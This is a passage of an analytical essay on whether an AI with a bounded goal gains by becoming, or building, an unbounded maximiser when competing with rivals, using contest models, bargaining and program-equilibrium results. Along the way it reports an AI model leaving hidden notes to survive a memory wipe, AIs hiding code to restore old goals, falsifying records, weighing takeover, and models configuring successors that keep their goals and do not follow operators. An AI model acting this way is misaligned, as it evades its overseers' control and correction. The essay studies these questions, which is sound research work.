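| 20 (honest) | 16.7% | 2.8 | 13.9 | 0.56 | 69.4 |
| 100 (linear maximiser) | 50% | 25 | 25 | −15 | 25 |
| Rising without limit | towards 100% | towards 100 | towards 0 | towards −80 | towards 0 |

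Competing as a maximiser triples the AI's chance of winning, but it then exerts 25 units of effort for a 50% chance of a prize worth 20 to it, so it would be better off staying out. The AI does best by acting as if the prize were worth about half its true value, like the other underdogs that faced a much stronger rival.

The loss shrinks as the AI's needs grow. If it needed 60 units, it would earn 8.4 by being honest, 5 by competing as a linear maximiser and 9 by acting on a valuation of about 43. At 100 units, the bounded and linear objectives lead to the same behaviour.

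### A prize that the sides can share

A bounded AI does much better if the prize can be divided, because it no longer has to compete for 80 units it doesn't need. Let each side's share of the 100 units equal its share of total effort. The AI's payoff is the number of units it wins, up to 20, minus its effort.

If the AI spends 4 units of effort and the maximiser spends 16, the AI gets exactly 20 units of the prize. It has no reason to spend more, and if it spent slightly less, it would lose about 4 units of the prize for each unit of effort saved. The maximiser's best reply to an effort of 4 is √(100 · 4) − 4 = 16, so neither side would gain by changing its effort.

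| | AI stays bounded | AI competes as a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effort | 4 | 25 |
| Maximiser's effort | 16 | 25 |
| Units the AI wins | 20 | 50 |
| AI's own-terms payoff | 16 | −5 |
| Maximiser's payoff | 64 | 25 |

No other objective would do better for the AI, even if the maximiser could see the change and knew that it was permanent. Whatever objective the AI adopts, it ends up making some effort x. The maximiser's best reply brings total effort to 10√x, so the AI wins 100x/(10√x) = 10√x units. Up to x = 4, its payoff is

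10√x − x

which rises all the way to 16. Above x = 4, the AI has all the units it needs, and its payoff is 20 − x, which falls. Its best effort is therefore 4, which it already makes without changing anything.

An AI that wanted a margin of safety could aim for 30 units instead of 20. It would have to spend 9, reducing its payoff to 11, but would still be far better off than as a maximiser.

These figures assume that the limit of 20 applies to the units the AI wins before deducting effort. If the AI instead needs 20 units left after deducting effort, it can spend about 7.6 and win about 27.6, while the maximiser spends 20 and keeps about 52. If the AI competed as a maximiser, it would have 25 units left, which is also enough. The change would no longer harm the AI, but it would gain nothing.

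In this contest the maximiser has more reason to change its objective than the bounded AI does. Under the original assumption, the bounded AI takes 20 units however hard the maximiser competes, so the maximiser always gets 80 and can only affect how much both sides spend. If it visibly acted as if the prize were worth 10 instead of 100, it would spend 1.6 and the AI would spend 0.4, leaving the maximiser with 78.4 and the AI with 19.6. Against another linear maximiser, the same restraint would reduce its payoff from 25 to about 8, so an AI that turns itself into a maximiser also gives its rival a reason to keep competing hard.

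### When exaggerating does pay

A bounded AI can gain by acting on a higher valuation if it is already the favourite. Suppose winning still adds 20 to its payoff, measured by its original goal, but each unit of effort reduces that payoff by only 0.1 because the AI has few other uses for the resources. The prize is then worth 200 units of effort to the AI, twice what it is worth to the maximiser. The AI's payoff is 8.9 if it acts on its true valuation and close to 10 if it acts on an extremely high one. But if it became a linear maximiser that gave effort its full weight, it would act on a valuation of 100 instead of 200, and its payoff would be only 7.5.

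An underdog can gain by raising its valuation first if its rival can then change its own objective. Against a maximiser that values an indivisible prize at 100, the AI gains this way only if it needs more than about 50 units. Suppose it needs 80. If the maximiser picks its best objective in response, the AI earns 11.25 by acting on 80, 15 by acting on 100 as a linear maximiser would, and 28.5 by acting on 1,000. Most of the gain therefore comes from overvaluing the prize far more than an ordinary maximiser would. If the maximiser couldn't change its objective, the AI would earn 15.8 by acting on 80 and only 15 by acting on 100.

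When the highest effort always wins, the AI gains from exaggerating its valuation only if the maximiser's valuation is less than about 1.87 times its own. For a prize of 100 units, this means the AI must need at least about 54. An AI that needs 60 earns 4.5 by acting as if it valued the prize at 30, its best low valuation, and 7 by acting as if it valued the prize at 1,000. If it acts as a linear maximiser, it loses 20, because it spends a lot of effort but not enough to make its rival stay out. An AI that needs 20 earns 0.5 by acting as if it valued the prize at 10, and loses at least 30 by matching or exceeding the maximiser's valuation.

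With three or more active contestants, even an underdog can gain by slightly exaggerating its valuation. But a bounded AI that needs 20 units would do best to stay out of a contest against two maximisers for an indivisible prize of 100, because they would spend 50 between them without it. If the prize can be divided, the bounded AI can still take its 20 units at an effort of 12, for a payoff of 8. If it competed as a third maximiser, it would lose 2.2. Exaggerating helps only if it needs more than the third of the prize that a maximiser would win. If it needs 40 units, it earns 11.1 by competing as a maximiser and 12 by acting as if the prize were worth about 117.

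In the last case, survival depends on relative position. In the two-sided contest for a divisible prize, the bounded AI finishes with 16 units and the maximiser with 64. If their owner then shut down whichever had gathered less, the bounded AI would not survive. If it competed as a maximiser, it would tie at 25 units and survive half the time. Judged by its original goal, competing this way leaves it 21 worse off, so it should do so only if survival is worth more than 42. This case can apply to a bounded AI facing a maximiser only if a market, an investor or a developer compares the two and removes the loser. An AI that understood the rule could also compete for rank while keeping its goal, since surviving would serve that goal.

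### Could competition force the change anyway?

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that AIs will generally protect their goals, because an AI that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one exception, in which an AI might give itself a desire for costly revenge and show this to its rivals to make them less likely to attack. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a more general version, in which an AI chooses its future preferences to better serve its present ones.

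Having the option to compete as a maximiser can leave an AI worse off, even though it could decline to use it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, cite a proof that the ability to self-modify is harmless to a perfectly rational agent, and show that it can harm agents whose reasoning is limited. In a contest, it can harm even perfect reasoners if their rivals have it too. For example, three equal contestants who can all exaggerate their valuations end up worse off than if none of them could.

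A more pessimistic argument is that bounded AIs won't survive unless they change. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge discusses a worry from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". If AIs copy themselves and spread very quickly, they might compete so fiercely that they lose every value that doesn't help them win.

The main reply is that an AI can compete like a maximiser without becoming one. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses this idea, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Two agents with different goals can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them. A bounded AI that will need more resources later to survive already has a reason to compete for them now.

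Carlsmith doubts that this always works, and the main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a contest, it doesn't count the effort it spends as a loss. Suppose a locust spends all of its 50 units on a divisible prize of 100. The bounded AI can still win its 20 units, but it must spend 12.5, which leaves a payoff of 7.5, compared with 16 against a linear maximiser. If the locust had 100 units to spend, the AI would do best to stay out.

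The locust does have an advantage, but the AI would lose by copying it. If both spent 50 units, the AI would win 50 but need only 20 of them, leaving it 30 worse off than if it had never competed. It also cannot agree with the locust to spend less, because the locust does not want to save.

Carlsmith also suggests that an agent with good values might be at a disadvantage because it refuses to lie or has vulnerable people to protect. These handicaps make winning harder without making the prize more valuable, so an AI that has them is more of an underdog and has even less to gain from exaggerating how much it values winning.

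### If losing means losing everything

So far, a bounded AI that lost kept whatever it hadn't spent. Gans uses a harsher model, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The strongest agent leaves something for the others if its goal is bounded, but nothing if it is a maximiser. A bounded AI could therefore lose even the few units it needs.

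The AI's true valuation should include what it would lose. Suppose it already holds 60 units, all of which it needs, and a maximiser tries to take them. The units are worth 60 to both sides, so the AI is no longer an underdog. Becoming a linear maximiser would change nothing, because a linear maximiser also values 60 units at 60.

The AI could still gain by overvaluing what it holds. If the highest effort wins, visibly acting as if its 60 units were worth 600 raises its payoff from 0 to 27, provided that the maximiser can't change its own objective. A bounded AI defending something it fully needs therefore has an incentive to change its objective, but it can gain by valuing what it has far more, without wanting unlimited amounts more.

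If a defeated AI loses whatever it saved, an AI with a bounded goal can fight harder than a maximiser. Suppose each side starts with 100 units. The winner adds a prize of 100 to whatever it hasn't spent, and the loser keeps nothing. An AI that needs only 20 units can spend everything, because the prize alone would cover its needs. A maximiser opposing it spends only about 73, because it wants to keep its savings if it wins. Under the Tullock rule, the bounded AI wins 58% of the time. If it became a maximiser, both sides would spend about 67 and it would win half the time.

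An AI that fears disaster might also try to seize control to prevent it. *Risk-Averse AIs* concludes that a risk-averse AI would usually prefer a likely payment, which it could use to soften a disaster, to a takeover that would prevent one but is less likely to succeed. But this argument fails if the AI is almost sure that a takeover would succeed, in which case it might attempt one without changing its goal.

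### Repeated contests and growing strength

Winning may also make a contestant stronger in the next contest, for example by letting it buy better equipment. Suppose the indivisible contest happens twice, the AI needs 20 new units each time, and the winner of the first contest pays half as much for the same effort in the second.

The AI expects to earn 1.63 in the second contest if it wins the first and 0.17 if it loses, so the advantage adds about 1.5 to the value of the first prize. For the maximiser, the corresponding figures are 82.6 and 51, so the advantage adds about 31.6. The true valuations in the first contest therefore rise from 20 to about 21.5 for the AI and from 100 to about 131.6 for the maximiser.

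The AI should fight slightly harder than it would in a single contest, but it is now further behind the maximiser, which can make more use of the advantage. If the maximiser's objective is fixed, the AI's best acting valuation in the first contest is about 11.7, still well below its true valuation. Adding more later contests of the same kind would widen the gap further. The result could be different if the AI needed to win the first contest to have any chance later. These calculations also leave out reputation. An AI that fought hard in one contest might deter different rivals in the next.

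An AI that wants to be stronger can improve its abilities instead of changing its goal. In the indivisible contest, halving its cost of effort raises the AI's payoff from 0.56 to 1.63, whereas doubling its acting valuation would leave it with a loss of 2.45.

Becoming more capable has its own risks for an AI if it means building a successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs have reason to fear more capable successors, but accepts that an arms race could produce such successors even if no AI wanted them. Salib expects AIs to resist such races better than people do, citing research suggesting that AIs can cooperate more easily.

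### Threats and bargaining

Rivals can also settle without fighting. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks depends on what it expects from conflict compared with cooperation, so an AI that is less likely to win has less reason to fight. A bounded AI is easy to settle with because, if the prize can be divided, the maximiser can let it have 20 units and keep the other 80, which leaves both better off than the contest does.

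Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a maximiser, an AI that wants as much as possible, might ignore any offer smaller than a substantial share of control over the future. This makes it hard to make a deal with, but can also make it a strong negotiator. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better in bargaining when they send an agent who is less desperate for a deal.

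An indivisible prize can therefore give the bounded AI a reason to become a maximiser, if one side can pay the other to withdraw. Suppose the two sides split equally what they save by not fighting. If the AI stays bounded, it expects 0.56 from a fight and the maximiser expects 69.4, a total of about 70. Settling saves 30, so each side gains 15, and the AI receives a payment of about 15.6. If the AI becomes a linear maximiser first, each side expects 25 from a fight, and they settle at 50 each. This more than covers the 20 units the AI needs, so it ends up about 4.4 better off than with the 15.6 it would get by staying bounded.

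The AI gains here because it doesn't have to carry out its threat. If the talks fail, it must fight as a maximiser and loses 15, whereas it would have gained 0.56 by staying bounded. Becoming a maximiser is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 22%. The other side could also adopt a more aggressive objective before the talks begin. Hadfield and Koh warn that letting people freely choose the preferences of the agents that bargain for them could start a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from agreement.

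## Could an AI make the change believable, and would it get what it wanted afterwards?

In the earlier example, the bounded AI was already the favourite, with a prize worth 200 units of effort to it and 100 to the maximiser. Visibly acting on an extremely high valuation raised the AI's payoff from 8.9 to about 10. If that valuation is 10,000, the AI spends 98 units and the maximiser spends about 1.

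The AI would do even better by faking the change. If the maximiser believed it and spent 1 unit, an AI that had kept its old objective would spend only 13 and earn 17.3. Without proof of the change, the maximiser will therefore spend as much as before, like the rivals in Katz's model who can't see the contract.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees with Omohundro that AIs normally have a reason to protect their goals, but lists some exceptions. In one, an AI adopts the goal of honouring its commitments and lets others verify that it has done so. Bostrom suggests that AIs able to change their goals openly could enforce deals with one another this way.

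### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can read each other's text. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that can read the other's. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched earns no more than if both had defected.

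Tennenholtz also proved that programs like these can support any combination of payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others couldn't stop it from getting. Suppose two contestants value a prize at 1 and choose their efforts in steps of 0.01. Each submits a program that spends 0.01 if the other program is identical, and 1 if it isn't. Each contestant then earns 0.49 instead of 0.25. A contestant that submits a different program faces an effort of 1 and can't earn anything.

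A bounded AI could gain more from such programs than from a new objective. In the contest for an indivisible prize of 100 units, an AI that needed 20 earned 0.56 and the maximiser earned 69.4. If both instead submit a program under which the AI spends 0.1 and the maximiser spends 0.3, the AI wins a quarter of the time and earns 4.9, while the maximiser earns 74.7. Either side can punish the other for submitting a different program. The AI only has to threaten to spend 2 units, because the maximiser could then earn at most 73.7, which is less than the 74.7 it earns under the shared program.

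But the theorem also allows programs that leave the AI with almost nothing. The two sides still have to bargain over which programs to submit, so either might want to look aggressive beforehand.

Programs that check for identical text are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two of them will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. It constructs agents that instead look for a proof that the other will cooperate, so they can cooperate with many different programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether agents that use different methods of this kind cooperate with each other, and reports that the various proof-based agents do.

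*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a method that is easier to build. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. The simulated program may start another simulation, but the chain ends when one program cooperates outright. If the probability is 5%, the average chain has 19 simulations. With three players, each program would have to simulate the other two, so each simulation would start 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations could grow without end.

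Simulation works even when nobody can interpret the AI's program. A maximiser could run a copy of the AI in a mock contest and see how much it spent. But the maximiser would have to know that the copy was the same system that would compete later, and that the copy couldn't tell the mock contest from the real one.

### What a rival could learn about a trained model

Reading a trained model's code reveals much less than reading a short program, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Hadfield and Koh write that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." They also cite work that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences.

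The AI could show its rival the reward that trained it, but the rival still couldn't be sure how the AI would behave. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a reward modelled on hunger. The agent is rewarded for reducing an internal need, so in one episode it can never collect more relief than the need it started with. In several tasks, agents trained with a standard learning method still learned to get the relief without serving the reward's purpose. A rival who read this reward function would know that it was bounded, but not what the agent would do to get it.

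A rival also needs to know how hard the AI will pursue its goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models used their abilities on a task. They tested those abilities separately on subtasks to estimate how well each model could have done on the whole task. Most models didn't use their abilities fully, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. Newer models may behave differently, but the result shows why a stated valuation of 10,000 doesn't guarantee the effort that the formulas predict.

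Outside evaluators can examine more than a published report. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version and other materials. A competitor would seldom get such access, because it could use the information to find the AI's weaknesses. If the two sides meet often, the competitor can instead learn from how hard the AI fights, as the bidding agents did in Kolumbus and Nisan's repeated auctions.

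### A change that lasts

A rival that could read the AI's objective would also have to know that the AI wouldn't change it back. Once the maximiser had cut its effort to 1 unit, the AI would rather spend 13 units than 98. It would restore its old objective if it still could, and a maximiser that expected this wouldn't cut its effort. If the AI couldn't restore the old objective, the maximiser would have a reason to cut its effort, but the AI would have no way to stop its successor after the contest.

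The change is easier to believe and harder to reverse when the AI modifies itself than when it builds a separate successor. An AI that builds a successor and stays in charge keeps its old goal, so it will want to recall the successor as soon as the rival retreats. An AI that turns itself into a maximiser won't want to change back, because doing so would be bad by its new objective.

However, an AI that changed its objective might also hide a program that would later restore the old one. Hadfield and Koh report a similar case, in which an Anthropic model, expecting developers to wipe its memory during a safety test, tried to leave hidden notes for its future instances. To convince a wary rival, an AI that had changed its objective would have to show that no such program existed, which is harder than showing what its current objective is.

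The new objective only has to last until both sides have made their efforts, so the AI could give it an expiry date. But if the contest can be delayed, the maximiser can wait for the new objective to expire. In the example, the maximiser earns about 0.01 against an AI that acts on a valuation of 10,000, but 11.1 once the AI's old objective has returned.

The successor would also have a reason to remove its expiry date, since more time would let it acquire more. Designers could forbid it to change its own code, but it might then build other agents that have no expiry date. Omohundro warned in *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that an AI with such a restriction might build agents to do what it couldn't do itself.

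Designers could instead make the successor value only what it held on the final day. It would then have no reason to extend its life, but also no reason to leave anything in good condition. It might wear out equipment or run up debts that came due the next day, and the original AI would have to deal with the damage.

A limited mandate could make the successor value only this prize, at 10,000, and give it a fixed budget. A budget of 100 would preserve nearly all of the gain because it would make the maximiser quit, but little of the gain would remain with a budget of 50. The maximiser would then spend about 21, and the AI would earn 9.1, only slightly more than with its old objective.

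But a budget restricts only the resources the AI hands over. A successor that values the prize so highly has a strong reason to find more resources elsewhere or to break the rules of the contest. Its designers would have to foresee these possibilities.

The AI could also ask a third party to lock the new objective until the contest was over and then restore the old one. The maximiser would have to trust the third party not to unlock the objective early, and the AI would have to trust it to unlock the objective at all. The successor would have a reason to interfere with both. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may need to deal with one another through approved platforms, which could monitor them or make them disclose information. Such a platform might enforce a lock, but they also note that the systems needed to identify and register AI agents don't exist yet, and that agents might be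 able to erase or falsify records of their actions.

### Who keeps the prize?

A lawyer who wins an inheritance case takes a fee, and the client gets the rest. But an unbounded successor has no reason to hand over what it wins unless its objective includes the original goal. The earlier calculations assumed that whatever the AI won would go to that goal.

Suppose instead that the prize serves the original goal only with probability k after a win. The favourite that acts on an extremely high valuation wins almost every time, so its payoff is about

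20k − 10

This is better than the 8.9 it would get with its old objective only if k is above about 94%. In the earlier bargaining example, a bounded AI that needed 20 units could expect about 15.6 units if it stayed bounded, or 50 if it first became a maximiser. Even if the talks were certain to succeed, it would gain from the change only if its successor had more than about a 78% chance of delivering the 20 units.

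The AI could try to raise that chance by putting its old goal inside the new one. The successor might supply the hospital with its 20 units before anything else, and then acquire as much as it could. If the hospital's needs really came first, the successor would have to keep meeting them as it grew. This could satisfy the old goal if that goal is indifferent to excess.

A maximising successor couldn't satisfy a goal that forbids excess. In the bargaining example, the successor ends up with 30 units more than the hospital needs. If each extra unit counted as a loss of 0.15 or more under the original goal, the total loss would outweigh the gain of 4.4 from bargaining as a maximiser. The loss would also grow, because the successor would keep acquiring units.

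Many simple goals include nothing about side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out that an AI could carry out an instruction to filter spam by shutting down the whole internet. The usual remedy is to add prohibitions, but a more powerful AI needs more of them because it can affect more of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore study goals that limit an AI's overall impact. An AI with such a goal would have a reason not to build an unbounded successor, provided that the successor's impact counted as part of the AI's own.

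### Becoming a maximiser with no rival

Stuart Armstrong made a different argument in his 2011 essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He argued that a satisficing AI might become a maximiser even if it had no rival. A satisficer is an agent that stops looking for improvements once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it stops once it is 90% sure that it has made 10. Armstrong uses "maximiser" for any agent that chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, even if that utility has an upper limit.

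If the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target, it could work through the plan itself or turn itself into a maximiser of the same utility. The maximiser will do at least as well on average, because it never settles for a worse option. If the AI can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simplest way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that satisficers could be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a way to rule this out.

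One commenter objected that a satisficer would have no reason to change if it could already reach its target. Another invented a game show in which it couldn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and her expected total would be 9, which meets her target. Another reply was that Sally could meet her target without changing her code if she chose a whole plan in advance instead of judging each offer separately. Armstrong accepted the point, but took it to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations.

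Other commenters thought Armstrong had described the wrong kind of agent. A gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields 10 on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent that gets no extra utility from any paperclip after the ninth would turn it down and make nine. That agent wouldn't want an unbounded maximiser to replace it, because the maximiser might prefer the gamble. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was mostly about words.

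The bounded AI in the contests is an agent of this second kind. It already does the best it can to secure its 20 units, so Armstrong's argument gives it no reason to change. The competitive argument also differs because a contestant that inflates its valuation adopts a new utility function, whereas Armstrong's satisficer keeps the same one and only pursues it harder. The contestant makes this change because of how its rival will respond, and Armstrong explicitly sets aside cases where others treat an agent worse for being a maximiser.

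One commenter saw a more practical danger, which also applies to bounded maximisers. An AI might build a subordinate that gathers as many resources as possible, because that may be easier to write than one that stops at a set amount. The subordinate might then carry on after the AI had enough, and an AI that is indifferent to excess would have no reason to stop it. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that couldn't change its own code could still build a maximiser. But a third thought a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition.

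Armstrong later described agents that don't turn into maximisers. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) considers one that wants its expected utility to stay between two limits. Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its utility will be the one it picks. Always picking the larger would give it 2/3 on average, which is too much if it wants about 1/2. Picking at random would give it an average of 1/2.

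For some targets, the agent might pick the larger number only when both are above 1/2, and pick at random otherwise. Armstrong gives the average as 19/48, but the correct figure is 25/48. Picking at random already averages 1/2, and sometimes picking the larger number can only raise that. The mistake doesn't affect the main point that an agent with an upper limit on its expected utility can have a reason not to maximise it.

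*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes another agent, which wants an average between 4 and 6. It has options worth 0, 5 and 10, and one of them will disappear at random. A maximiser would take the better of the two that remained and get about 8.3 on average. The agent could instead take 5 whenever it was available and choose at random between 0 and 10 when it wasn't, for an average of 5. It could even choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, which also averages 5.

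Agents like these aren't necessarily safe. Armstrong notes that one could reach its target by mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. It might also avoid information that would push its expectations outside the range. In reply to a comment, Armstrong called the design highly unstable and said it would usually change into something else, though not necessarily a maximiser. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a later work, also gives agents a target for the average of some variable instead of telling them to maximise it.

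### Do AI systems choose their successors' goals?

AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its production systems as of May 2026. In one project, people asked AI agents to work out whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and the agents nearly solved the problem in a combined total of over 800 hours. By September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could do most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

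People still decide what these systems are for. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that an attacker who gained control of an AI research agent inside a laboratory could subtly influence later systems. Outsiders have trouble judging how fast this work is moving. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

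The closest experiment on the choice of a successor is in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026). Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on different answers to what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its preferences or its goal. The training texts contained no wishes about what should happen to any of these. Hao and Ho then asked the models how to configure a more capable successor.

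Models trained to identify with their goal chose a successor that followed its operator in only 46% of responses, compared with 96% for models without this training. The trained models made the successor a continuation of themselves in 44% and put it under their own authority in 10%. In another scenario, the model was the last system with its goal, and nobody could change the successor's configuration later. The trained models gave the successor the same goal in 98% of responses. When Hao and Ho asked the models without this training a similar question about preferences, those models also kept their own preferences in 98% of responses, so the training didn't create this tendency.

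These choices fit Bostrom's argument that an AI has a reason to preserve its goals. But the models only answered hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no rival would have responded to the successor's goal, so the models had no strategic reason to change it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar question, which lets a model make its successor follow either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. Neither option is a goal chosen for its effect on a rival.

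No published experiment appears to have given an AI system a bounded goal and let it choose between a bounded and an unbounded successor. Researchers could run such an experiment with the contest for 100 units. They could tell a model that it needs 20 units, let it choose its successor's objective, and vary whether the opponent sees the choice before deciding how much to spend. If the model chose an unbounded successor just as often when the opponent couldn't see the choice, strategic commitment would be an unlikely explanation for it.
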